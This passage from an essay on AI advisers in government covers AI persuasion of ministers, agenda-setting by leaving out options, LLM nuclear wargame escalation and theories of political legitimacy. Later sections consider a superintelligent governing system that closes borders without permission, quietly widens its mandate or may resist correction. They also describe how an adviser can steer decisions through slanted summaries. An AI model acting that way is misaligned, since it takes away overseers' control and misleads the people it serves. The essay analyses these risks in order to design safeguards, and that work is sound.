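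A cabinet adviser's job is to inform ministers, not to persuade them. But in the opinion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade people by providing information, because earlier work had found this most effective. A long, confident briefing full of facts could therefore persuade ministers even if nobody designed it to.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect among the people who answered a follow-up survey had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline is more reassuring for public opinion, which can recover before an election, than for government. A minister may sign a contract within an hour of reading the advice, and the contract remains in force after she changes her mind. She might also consult the system every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain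 or compound the effect.

A change of opinion is not always harmful. A minister who learns that the vaccine prevents transmission should be more in favor of giving it to nurses first. Persuasion undermines her control when false claims would have worked equally well, as they seem to have done here.

### The cost of saying no

A minister who thinks the advice is wrong may still hesitate to reject it. Suppose she would suffer one unit of political damage for following a mistaken recommendation, because she could blame the system, but five units for overruling a correct one. If she and the system disagree and one of them must be right, overruling it minimizes her expected damage only if she is more than 83% sure she is right. If she were 70% sure, she would protect herself by following advice she thinks is probably wrong.

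The numbers are invented, but they show that rules about blame affect how free she is to decide. Rejecting the advice is riskier for her if it is published and less risky if it stays confidential, as with the UAE's cabinet advisers. Parliament could reduce the imbalance by requiring her to give reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one, so that "the system advised it" would no longer be a sufficient defence.

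### Choosing the options

An adviser can settle an outcome without deciding it, or even recommending anything, if it controls the list of options. Political scientists call this agenda-setting. Suppose that nine ministers must choose who gets the vaccine first, and that they rank three plans as follows:

| Ministers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Older people | Nurses | Remote province |
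| Three | Nurses | Remote province | Older people |
| Three | Remote province | Older people | Nurses |

The AI adviser drafts a cabinet paper that compares the two plans it rates as most practical. Ministers would choose the plan for older people over the plan for nurses by six votes to three, the plan for nurses over the plan for the province by six to three, and the plan for the province over the plan for older people by six to three. An adviser with data on the ministers' preferences could therefore make any of the three plans win by leaving out one of the others. The paper could still be accurate, every minister could vote freely, and the record would show a clear majority.

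Circular preferences like this may be uncommon. If one plan would beat each of the others, the adviser could change the result only by leaving that plan out, and ministers would be more likely to notice. With a single minister, the adviser can likewise change the result only by removing options she would have preferred. But she may not notice a missing option if the system also prepared the background material.

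Summaries can have a similar effect. Suppose that vaccinating older people first would save 1,000 lives and 8,000 years of life, while vaccinating nurses first would save 800 lives and 16,000 years. A summary that reports only lives saved favours vaccinating older people first, and one that reports only years of life favours starting with nurses. Both are true, but each leaves out the conflict of values that the minister is supposed to resolve.

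In Fisher and colleagues' budget experiment, biased models influenced people by stressing some considerations over others. But participants could always see all four areas of spending, so the experiment did not test what happens when an adviser leaves an option out. Omission could have a larger effect, because people cannot object to a plan they have never heard of.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy for over-reliance is to decide before seeing the advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance but does not eliminate it. The medical experts and the cadets all answered before they saw any recommendation, and bad advice still changed some of their answers. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so they do not show how much answering first helped.

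Deciding first could also make people stubborn, especially if they already prefer advice that confirms their opinions. Rejecting good advice can be as dangerous as accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output. A minister might therefore do better to write down a provisional choice and what evidence would change her mind. She should also list the options she wants to compare, because if she made her first choice from the AI adviser's list, the adviser would still control which options she considered.

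Hackenburg and colleagues tested two other remedies. They gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. The debaters then used more facts, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A cabinet could limit the length of AI briefings and leave time between a briefing and a decision. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and shortening a briefing does not necessarily make it more accurate.

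The case for several advisers depends on their independence. If three advisers are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and the minister will trust it more. Three copies of one model would be close to this worst case, and even models from different companies may make some of the same errors. Several advisers would help most with the agenda if each proposed its own options before seeing the others'.

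Assigned dissent, in which someone has to argue against the favoured plan, guards against flattery because disagreement becomes part of the job. An AI system could do this for every cabinet paper, but might do it poorly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their prior beliefs, as measured beforehand. If the same model recommends a plan and then argues against it, the minister may hear a weak objection and conclude that the plan has no serious faults. A ministry could instead ask several models for a recommendation and assign the dissent to one that disagreed with the favoured plan. A human dissenter would need enough time and staff to answer a system that can produce dozens of claims in a few minutes.

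### What is unknown about senior politicians

These experiments tested online volunteers, cadets, medical experts and police officers, but not ministers or heads of government, who could be easier or harder to influence. Politicians are used to dealing with people who want something from them, and they have rivals who will attack a bad decision. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew a lot about the subject, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. But ministers work under time pressure and decide on many subjects they have never studied.

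The experiments also test one person with one adviser. In government, advice passes through officials, ministers' offices and cabinet committees. Any of them might catch a mistake, but each might also assume that someone else has checked the advice, particularly if they all use the same AI system. An experiment with individuals cannot show which happens more often.

A government could test how AI advice affects decision-makers without risking a real decision. It could ask teams of former ministers and serving officials to work through a simulated epidemic with AI briefings, some of which gave a false figure, slanted a summary or left out an option. Some teams would write down their own options before reading the briefing, and others would read it first. Researchers could then count how many planted faults each team found and how often those faults changed the decision. Green's rule would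 require evidence of this kind before the cabinet adopted an AI adviser.

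## Political judgement and whether it can be delegated

A minister who caught every fault in an AI system's briefing would still have to choose between plans that help different people. That choice takes political judgement, which is harder to delegate than analysis because nobody can check it against a known answer.

### What political judgement requires

Other skills are easy to mistake for political judgement. In the vaccine example, a forecaster predicts how many people will die under each plan, an epidemiologist explains why the predictions differ, and an administrator gets the doses to clinics under rules someone else made. They could all do their jobs perfectly without settling whether older people or nurses should be vaccinated first.

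Aristotle called the ability to make such choices well practical wisdom. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he distinguished it from scientific knowledge, which concerns things that cannot be otherwise, and from craft, which aims at a product. He observed that young people can excel at geometry but lack practical wisdom, because practical wisdom depends on long experience of particular situations. A new minister might want a fair plan but not notice that daytime-only clinics exclude people who work day shifts.

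Hannah Arendt, in her 1967 essay *Truth and Politics*, described political thinking as considering a question from the standpoints of people who are absent. For example, a minister judging a plan that affects a remote province has to imagine how she herself would see it if she lived there. She then has to reach her own conclusion rather than count the residents' votes or copy their feelings.

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Max Weber contrasted people who act on their convictions whatever the results with those who accept responsibility for the foreseeable consequences of their actions. He also thought a good official carries out orders conscientiously even when he disagrees with them, while a political leader must take personal responsibility for what he does.

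An AI system might come to meet Aristotle's and Arendt's requirements, at least in part. It can learn from records of far more cases than any minister will see, and the Habermas Machine already predicts how individual citizens will rank a statement. Weber's requirement is different because it concerns the decision-maker's position, and a system could forecast every consequence of a plan without being responsible for any of them.

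### Nine hundred lives or eight hundred

Suppose the health ministry has two plans for its two million doses. Half of the country's ten million people live in cities. Plan A saves 900 lives, mostly in cities, while plan B saves 800, spread evenly:

| Plan | Lives saved in cities | Lives saved elsewhere | Total | Gap in lives saved per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 200 | 900 | 100 |
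| B | 400 | 400 | 800 | 0 |

One simple way to combine the two aims is to give each plan the score

lives saved − w × gap

where w is the weight on equality. A weight of 1 means that the country would give up one life in total to narrow the gap by one life per million. Plan A scores 900 − 100w and plan B scores 800, so the choice reverses at w = 1. Anyone with a lower weight should prefer plan A, and anyone with a higher weight should prefer plan B.

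An AI system could do much of this work. It could estimate the lives saved and show how errors would affect the choice. If plan A would save only 650 lives in cities, for instance, the weight at which the choice reverses falls to 0.56. It could also search for better plans. Suppose it finds a plan C that saves 500 lives in cities and 370 elsewhere, for a total of 870 with a gap of 26. Plan C is the best of the three for any weight between about 0.41 and 2.7, so people who had disagreed about A and B might agree on C.

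The system could not learn from the epidemic data what w should be. It could survey citizens, but someone would still have to decide how to combine their answers. Suppose three in five people have a weight of 0.5 and the rest have a weight of 2. If only A and B are available, the system would choose A using the median weight of 0.5, but B using the average of 1.1.

The formula also contains a judgement about what ought to be equal. Suppose that without any vaccine 2,000 people would die in cities and 1,000 elsewhere. Plan A leaves 1,300 deaths in cities and 800 elsewhere, a gap in death rates of 100 per million. Plan B leaves 1,600 and 600, a gap of 200 per million. Plan A has fewer deaths in total and a smaller gap, so someone who wants people to face equal risks of death should choose it however much weight they put on equality. A ministry that asked an AI system for "the fairest plan"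 would be leaving the choice of what to equalise to the system, or to whoever wrote its instructions.

### The argument against delegation

The case for keeping such choices in human hands goes like this:

1. Political decisions rank values that conflict.
2. No fact settles the ranking.
3. Whoever ranks them must share the consequences or answer to the people who do.
4. An AI system does neither.
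5. People should therefore not delegate political decisions to AI.

Many political decisions require ranking conflicting values, but some only seem to. Opponents in parliament may share a goal and disagree about how to reach it, and a new option can sometimes remove a conflict, as plan C did. An AI system that showed ministers which of their disagreements were factual would reduce the number of value conflicts they had to resolve, but would seldom eliminate them all.

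The claim that no fact settles the ranking is more controversial. Some philosophers think there are moral facts, and if they are right, one value of w might be correct. But citizens have no agreed way to find it. A government could show a bereaved family in the remote province how many doses were delivered, but it could not show them that the true weight on equality is 0.8. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that no fact settles the ranking in a way that people who disagree have reason to accept.

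The requirement to share the consequences or answer for them is too strict. A jury may have to decide whether a driver was reckless, which is partly a question of values, yet jurors do not share the driver's punishment and usually give no reasons. A more plausible requirement is that someone accountable to the public must adopt the ranking as their own. Parliament could meet this requirement by debating an AI system's proposed weight, voting for it and defending it at the next election.

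It is hard to dispute that present AI systems neither share the consequences of political decisions nor answer for them. They cannot catch the disease or lose a parent to it. The property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose might give a system something to lose, but that stake would have little to do with who got the vaccine. A system can give reasons, but, as Rost observed, the usual sanctions have no equivalent for it.

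With these corrections, the argument supports the narrower conclusion that an AI system should not make the final decision on how to rank values, but may calculate, search for options and apply a ranking that accountable people have adopted.

### Sætra's defence of AI technocracy

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, the political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020) accepts much of that division of labour but reaches a bolder conclusion. Sætra argues that the first purpose of politics is to find a society's fundamental values, and that governments should carry out the policies that best serve them. He also thinks AI may become better than people at finding and enacting such policies in some areas. If so, he concludes, AI should have the power to make policy in those areas, while people continue to set the goals.

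He tests the idea with an imaginary "magical decision box". A society discovers a box that accepts goals and constraints and produces policies. Rigorous tests show that it does much better than human experts, but nobody can work out how. Sætra asks whether the society should use it. He is explicit that AI in 2020 could not play this part, and he calls his defence shallow partly because it leaves aside bias, privacy and freedom. He considers five objections:

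| Objection | Sætra's answer |
|---|---|
| People need full political participation to be satisfied | Few people take part in making policy now, and a politics of basic values would be easier to join |
| People will not accept a government in which they do not participate | Everyone could take part equally in debates about values and in designing the algorithms |
| Computers should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing | That would rule out self-driving cars and even brake assistance |
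| People cannot understand how AI reaches its decisions | Politicians already rely on experts they cannot follow, and they can judge the results |
| Nobody is clearly accountable | The law could hold the producers responsible, or a human council could supervise the system |

Sætra's answers on participation have some practical support. In WeBuildAI, a project he cites, people affected by a food donation service helped design the algorithm that allocated its deliveries. The service became more efficient, and people thought its decisions were fairer. Sætra also requires that people keep democratic control of the fundamental values, supervise the system for bias and other unintended effects, and be able to take over if it fails or if they want to use it less.

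### Where the defence is weak

The main difficulty is separating values from policy. A democratic council could easily agree that the country should save lives and treat its regions fairly, but it could not choose between 900 lives and 800 on the basis of those values alone. If the council also sets w and defines equality, it has made the hardest part of the decision, and the AI system is a delegate with a detailed mandate. The system makes the political choice if the council specifies only general values. Sætra partly concedes this, since he follows the philosopher Arne Næss in holding that technical questions are political too.

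People also discover what they value by looking at particular cases. Citizens might endorse "lives first" in a general debate, then change their minds when they learn that plan A does little for the countryside. If they debated only fundamental values, they would miss the cases that make them reconsider. Aristotle doubted that general principles are enough for a similar reason.

The test of the magical box has a similar problem. People could compare the box's policies with those of human experts only if they already knew how to score them. A box that always chose plan A would have a perfect record by one standard and a poor one by another. A long run of good results would therefore show that the box was good at pursuing a stated goal, which is valuable, but not that it could choose goals.

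Sætra is right that a ban on AI decisions affecting wellbeing would be absurd. But his opponents can limit their objection to decisions that rank some people's interests above others'. Brake assistance would then be acceptable, because everyone in the car wants the car to stop. Letting AI allocate vaccines would be unacceptable unless accountable people had set the priorities.

Sætra discusses the philosopher John Danaher's reply that existing transparency problems do not justify more serious ones. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a paper on rule by algorithms, partly supports Sætra by arguing that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to them. Even so, Sætra's suggestion that people judge by results works poorly when the results take decades to appear, or when nobody can tell what another policy would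 have achieved.

Sætra's proposals on accountability also leave a gap, because voters cannot remove a software company for favouring cities, even if the company can be made to pay damages for a faulty forecast. The supervising council could answer for the system's priorities if its members understood the system well enough to control it. Sætra acknowledges that few people can do this now, and he makes education a condition of the whole scheme.

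He has since sounded more cautious. In the Pondering AI interview *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he said that democracies always contain some technocracy but "should be wary of trying to go all out". According to the University of Oslo, he has also argued that people who value human involvement in politics may need new and stronger arguments for it. This is a fair challenge to his critics, because many of them assume that democracy is valuable without explaining why a better-performing alternative would be worse.

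### The political leanings of AI models

If nobody specifies how much weight to give equality, an AI system that recommends plan A or plan B will in effect apply its own weight. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how models lean politically. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-play scenarios on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, leaned slightly to the right on average, but its scores varied so much that the difference from zero could have been chance.

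The political slant researchers find in models depends on what they ask. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) contrasts models' progressive answers to abstract questions with their more centrist positions on concrete policies. It cites one study that placed 96.3% of models in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass, a questionnaire about general attitudes. An AI adviser to a cabinet would deal mostly with concrete policies, so questionnaires like this may exaggerate the slant ministers would encounter.

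The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared models' answers to questions phrased in each side's preferred terms. An invented example would be asking about a "death tax" instead of an "inheritance tax". The terms shifted the answers in all 20 combinations of model and answer format, and some models changed sides. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote on parliamentary motions and reworded the voting instructions without changing their meaning. Smaller models sometimes switched their votes, but larger ones rarely did, and the overall leanings remained. Models may therefore be fairly steady when the wording is neutral and much less so when it is loaded, although the studies used different models and tasks. An official who drafts the question for an AI adviser could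 influence the answer without changing the system.

The language of the question can have an even larger effect. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues and found that changing the language shifted their positions more than any other method it tried. A government with several official languages might get different advice in each. The study also found that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, consistently supported the Chinese government's position, while the others mostly opposed it.

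Apart from such exceptions, the models have similar views. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), which reviews earlier research, reports that their values tend to match those of rich Western democracies, partly because of the text that developers train them on. Using a more capable model may not help, since *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models leaned further towards the libertarian left in every model family it tested. Arendt held that good judgement requires considering a question from many standpoints. A ministry that consulted five models with nearly the same outlook could easily overlook an objection obvious to a farmer in the remote province.

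A political leaning is not an error, and the minister has one too. But voters knew roughly what hers was when they elected her party, and they can vote the party out. They had no say in the AI system's leaning, which may also change with the next update.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also put AI models in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, all five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The worst was the only one not trained on human feedback. Those models are now obsolete, but later studies have examined the same danger in more detail.

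In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models could make concessions, from minor ones to complete surrender, but none did, even when losing.

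Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

Models reached full strategic nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. The other two times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation, and the simulation raised it at random to represent an accident. These accidents could only make a nuclear move more severe. The rules also gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and a side could win by gaining enough territory, regardless of how many people would have died. Models that escalated may therefore have been playing the game well. This makes the results weaker evidence of what they would recommend to a president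 who wanted above all to avoid a nuclear war.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used separate multiple-choice questions instead of a contest. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers on escalation, although the models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. The contrast with Payne's results suggests that the setting strongly affects how dangerous a model appears.

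The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. They had no human answers for comparison, so they could not tell whether the models were more or less aggressive than officials would be. However, they cite an earlier US-China wargame without nuclear options in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

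### From simulations to real leaders

Simulations between models cannot show how a human leader would behave in a crisis. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that wargames are usually meant to study human judgement under pressure, and that a game without people provides data only about the models. They suspect that models escalate partly because of the text they are trained on. Books on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while the private discussions in which officials express doubts rarely reach the training data.

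These experiments also don't show whether a leader would follow a model's advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence the assessments and options those people receive. To measure that influence, researchers would have to have officials play the game with AI systems as their advisers.

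The simulations can reveal how an adviser might fail. If a model's restraint disappears when the scenario includes a deadline, a government should not rely on tests conducted without one. Unstable answers are also a risk, because someone can rerun the model and pick the answer he wants. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat at random in one run out of five. An aide who favours a threat and asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one answer that agrees with him, and he could show the president only that one. Keeping a record of every run would make this harder.

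*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that responsibility and moral reasoning cannot be automated, but that refusing to use AI for analysis would carry its own risk. A defence ministry could simulate thousands of crises to find where they tend to get out of control, then ask its officials what they would do at those points.

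## Legitimacy when the AI outthinks the public

Even if an AI system overcame these weaknesses and governed better than any minister, people could still ask what gave it the right to govern them. In *On Estlund's democratic authority*, David Enoch distinguishes the permission a government may claim to issue and enforce commands from the power it may claim to create duties by commanding. If an AI system has the permission, the police may turn away a man who tries to jump the vaccine queue. If its commands also create duties, he does wrong by jumping the queue even if nobody catches him. A full right to govern includes both, and philosophers disagree about where it comes from.

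### Why knowing best is not enough

In 1993 the philosopher David Estlund argued against the view that if some people know what a society ought to do, there is a strong reason to give them the power to do it. By that reasoning, an AI system that knew best would have the same claim to power.

Estlund replied that authority does not follow from knowledge. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he discusses giving economists extra votes because they understand the economy better. Perhaps they do, but some reasonable citizens could doubt it, so nobody can expect all citizens to accept that expertise as a justification for the economists' power. Estlund calls the inference from expertise to power the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor who knows that her neighbour should get vaccinated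 can tell him so, but she has no right to order him to do it.

Estlund thinks bosses can be legitimate, but in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) he says that "because I know best" does not justify their authority. Expertise would justify authority only if the claim to expertise were generally acceptable, leaving aside people with crazy views. Caplan objects in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right.

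Caplan has a point that an ignorant majority can still win. But democrats usually defend majority voting because it gives each person an equal say, which an AI system governing alone does not. Estlund's test also gives different results for different parts of governing. An AI system with a long public record of accurate epidemic forecasts could have a generally acceptable claim to expertise in forecasting, but it would have no such record on whether nurses matter more than older people.

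Fabienne Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, takes a position between the two. She argues that expertise can ground legitimate political authority, but that many political questions are too complex for anyone to have sufficiently robust expertise. Supporters of rule by AI could answer that a superintelligence would have the expertise people lack. Her argument therefore leaves more room for AI than Estlund's, at least on questions with discoverable answers.

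### Reasons, results and freedom

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that those who use it must give reasons citizens can assess. A minister who protects nurses first can meet the second condition by explaining that infected nurses infect their patients. If she says instead that God told her to, citizens of other faiths cannot weigh her reason. An AI system would have the same problem if it could offer only a calculation that nobody could follow.

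In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz defends a theory that demands less understanding. On his "service conception", an authority earns its position by helping people act on reasons they already have. According to *The Service Conception*, a discussion of the theory, following the authority's commands must help a person act on those reasons better than she otherwise would. For example, a woman who wants to protect her frail father might do so better by following an official vaccination schedule than by guessing which of them should be vaccinated first. She need not understand the epidemiology, but she does need some way to tell whether the schedule works. Under the theory, a virologist who could devise a better schedule has much less reason to obey the official one.

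Robert Dahl argued against guardianship, or rule by those who know best, on the grounds that good enough guardians are impossible to find in practice. A board of doctors might understand a disease but not life in a remote province, and it might favour hospitals where its members work. Rost observes that a superintelligence could have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human group could have. If it did, opponents of guardianship would need other arguments, such as Estlund's. But Dahl also required guardians to be virtuous, and meeting that requirement for an AI system amounts to solving alignment.

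Philip Pettit's objection applies even to a virtuous ruler. He defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in your life, whether or not they use it. A tenant whose landlord can evict her at will is not free in this sense, however kind he is, because she has to keep him happy. An AI system that could cut off the remote province's vaccine at any time would dominate the province even if the lorries always arrived. In Pettit's view, a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share control over it equally.

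### Danaher on rule by algorithms

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), applies these concerns to ordinary software. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms gather and organise the data behind decisions, and so shape how people can take part in them. No machine has to seize power, and officials may still sign every order. Danaher sets aside the familiar worry that governments collect personal data secretly. He is concerned with opacity, the worry that nobody can understand how the system reaches its results. His argument is short:

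1. Legitimate procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and comprehension.
3. This reliance therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's "chaotic storage". The company's software puts each new item wherever a shelf has room, which wastes less space than keeping similar products together. Workers know the system's purpose, but they cannot find anything unless the software calculates a route for them. Danaher fears that governments could adopt one useful system after another until nobody can navigate public decision-making without them.

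Danaher argues that people must be able to examine the factors a system uses, not just know its purpose, though they need not examine every line of code. A taxpayer who knows only that the software picks out likely tax evaders cannot challenge it. Existing governments often miss this demanding standard, since few people understand the tax rules that officials already apply to them. Danaher accepts that citizens already defer to experts, but he regards this as a compromise that people should overcome if they can, and fears that data-mining will widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

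He does not recommend abandoning the software, because it can catch more tax evasion and might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. He looks for ways to keep people involved but finds problems with all of them. Human review does little if nobody can interpret the system. If only specialists can, review replaces rule by algorithms with rule by specialists. Drugs or implants that improved people's thinking might reduce differences between people, but would not let anyone follow a process with billions of data points. Citizens who recorded officials with wearable cameras would collect evidence but understand no more than before.

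Personal AI assistants could explain government systems to citizens, but most citizens would have to trust whoever built the assistants. Danaher also draws a warning from chess, where teams of people and computers once played better than either alone. The strongest human players were not always the best partners, because they overruled the computer too often. If success depends on deferring to the computer, an assistant may leave its user no more in control than before. Danaher thinks the most promising remedy is to combine a legal right to human review with enhancing people's abilities, but he doubts the enhancement will arrive in time.

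*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that illegitimacy comes from violated rights and obligations rather than from opacity itself. It replies to Danaher that algorithms do not seem to have obligations as human rulers do, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force. This may be true of the software, but a ministry that uses it still has obligations. The bus driver who receives no vaccine can demand an explanation from the minister, even if it makes no sense to demand one from the program.

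*Beyond transparency* argues that such an explanation should help the public scrutinise how the government uses its power and who is responsible. It criticises two common approaches, publishing information about the system and telling people what would have changed their result, because both leave citizens dependent on experts and officials. Under its proposal, the bus driver would learn who decided that transport workers were a low priority, which is more useful to him than the details of the model.

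### Rost's hypothesis

Danaher gives three reasons why it is hard to make algorithms understandable: laws protect their secrecy, machine learning produces results that even programmers often cannot explain, and many algorithms interact. He fears that such systems may grow beyond their creators' understanding. Rost considers a more extreme case, a system more intelligent than everyone who oversees it. He suggests that theories of government share an assumption he calls "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Nobody had to state this assumption while all governments consisted of people. In Rawls's theory, citizens must be able to follow an official's reasons; in Pettit's, to recognise arbitrary interference; and in Raz's, to judge the authority's record.

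Voters have never fully understood the institutions that govern them. Few can follow a central bank's economic models, for example, so they rely on economists outside the bank to object when it makes a mistake. Governments have probably depended on outside experts who can follow each institution's reasoning and warn everyone else. If so, this safeguard fails when no independent human expert can keep up with the AI, which may happen at different times in different fields.

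To examine that situation, Rost defines "bounded superintelligent authority" by five conditions:

1. An AI system far more capable than any person or human institution, across many subjects that matter to government, has a defined role in a structure with several levels of government.
2. The constitution limits its authority to a stated domain, such as checking compliance with treaties.
3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else.
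4. The constitution gives human institutions ways to constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role.
5. The role lapses unless people reauthorise it at regular intervals.

This is about as cautious as a superintelligent government could be. Rost does not claim that anyone could build it. He assumes a well-meaning system, so the problems he finds do not depend on misalignment.

He applies six tests, first to existing institutions whose overseers know less than they do, and then to the imagined one:

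| Test | Question | Existing case | What Rost finds there | Finding for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the arrangement meet a defensible standard for the right to govern? | COMPAS risk scores in US courts | Judges may consult a score whose method is a trade secret | Fails; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must the institution disclose, justify and face consequences? | Central banks | Largely passes | Depends on technical progress |
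| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators and modern emergency powers | Works while social pressure is strong | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can the governed contest and control it? | European Commission | Many formal checks, but weak political opposition | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Objections by national parliaments to EU laws | Parliaments can force a review but not a withdrawal | Fails; better design might help |
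| Resilience | Do failures stay contained? | Financial regulation after 2008 | More layers of supervision, but limited enforcement | Fails; better design might help |

In existing cases, these safeguards rely on people who expect a leader to step down and can punish him if he does not. Cincinnatus lived among such people. The Romans made him dictator in 458 BC with a limit of six months, and he resigned after dealing with the military crisis in 16 days. Modern emergency powers, by contrast, have tended to expand and outlast the emergency.

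A safeguard can also seem stronger than it is. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed EU law on collective action by workers. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but said this was because member governments did not support it, not because the parliaments were right. With more support from governments, the Commission could have kept the proposal.

### Opaque and incomprehensible reasoning

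The system fails Rost's test for legitimacy because citizens could not assess its reasons. Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning from incomprehensible reasoning. Reasoning is opaque when people lack access to it or the tools to interpret it. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, is opaque because its developer keeps the method secret, although the underlying statistics are simple. One study found that its predictions were no better than those of untrained volunteers. Disclosure or better research tools could remove opacity. Reasoning is incomprehensible when people could not follow it even with full access. A diligent citizen could get through a difficult 200-page judicial opinion, but no amount of diligence would help them follow reasoning that used mental operations people do not have.

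Many questions have answers that are hard to find but easy to check, and an AI system could keep much of its advantage on these even if people had to understand the case for its proposals. It might search billions of vaccine plans by a method nobody understands and find one that saves more lives in every region. Parliament could assess that plan without following the search, and Rawls's demand concerns the justification for a decision, not how someone thought of it. Rost therefore goes too far in expecting a superintelligence to be incomprehensible. Rost's reason is that a system confined to reasoning people could follow would lose the advantage that justified appointing it.

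The system would lose more legitimacy where the justification itself is too complex for the public to understand. Suppose it recommended closing every port for a month because of a chain of 10,000 small effects on food prices, migration and disease. Citizens could read a short summary, but they could not tell whether it gave the real reasons for the closure. Rost's objection applies to decisions of that kind. He accepts that if the reasoning turned out to be opaque rather than incomprehensible, engineers could solve the problem and his conclusion about legitimacy would change.

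### How a limited role expands

Rost thinks a superintelligence's limited role would probably grow, and describes three ways this could happen. In one, a legislature sees that the system has managed vaccines well and voluntarily puts it in charge of hospitals, then pensions. Each law is democratic, but together they could lead to gradual disempowerment. A rigid constitution that made such transfers difficult would slow this down.

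An AI system could also exceed its authority in a crisis. During an epidemic, for example, it might close borders without permission. If this worked, parliament would be tempted to approve the closure afterwards, which would set a precedent for the system to act without permission again. Rost suggests agreeing on emergency procedures in advance.

The remaining way for a system to expand its authority is through unclear limits on its mandate. Vaccine supply depends on roads, electricity and factories, so a system responsible for vaccines could find a good reason to manage any of these. An independent body would have to decide where the mandate ended, but the system would usually know more than that body about how roads affect vaccine supply.

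Because of these remedies, Rost thinks better design could address the subsidiarity problem. Rost thinks the same of the lack of resilience, which comes from relying on one system whose failure could affect everything it manages. Non-domination is harder to achieve. When a human institution dominates people, reformers can replace its officials or narrow its powers. But if the domination comes from the capability gap itself, changing the rules may leave the system with just as much uncontrolled power. Rost thinks political theory does not yet explain what control would mean in that situation.

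A superintelligence may or may not be corrigible. It might accept correction because its makers had aligned it to do so, or because its design made resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to achieve either at that level of capability. It might also accept correction because it had concluded that keeping people's trust helps it govern, but overseers would then be relying on a conclusion it might later revise.

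### Checks that fail together

Governments usually rely on several checks so that one can make up for another's weakness. For instance, legislators can question the governor of a secretive central bank and refuse to reappoint her. Rost argues that a superintelligence would weaken all these checks at once, because disclosure, questioning and sanctions each depend on overseers who can evaluate what the system did. Legitimacy and non-domination also depend on overseers' ability to evaluate the system.

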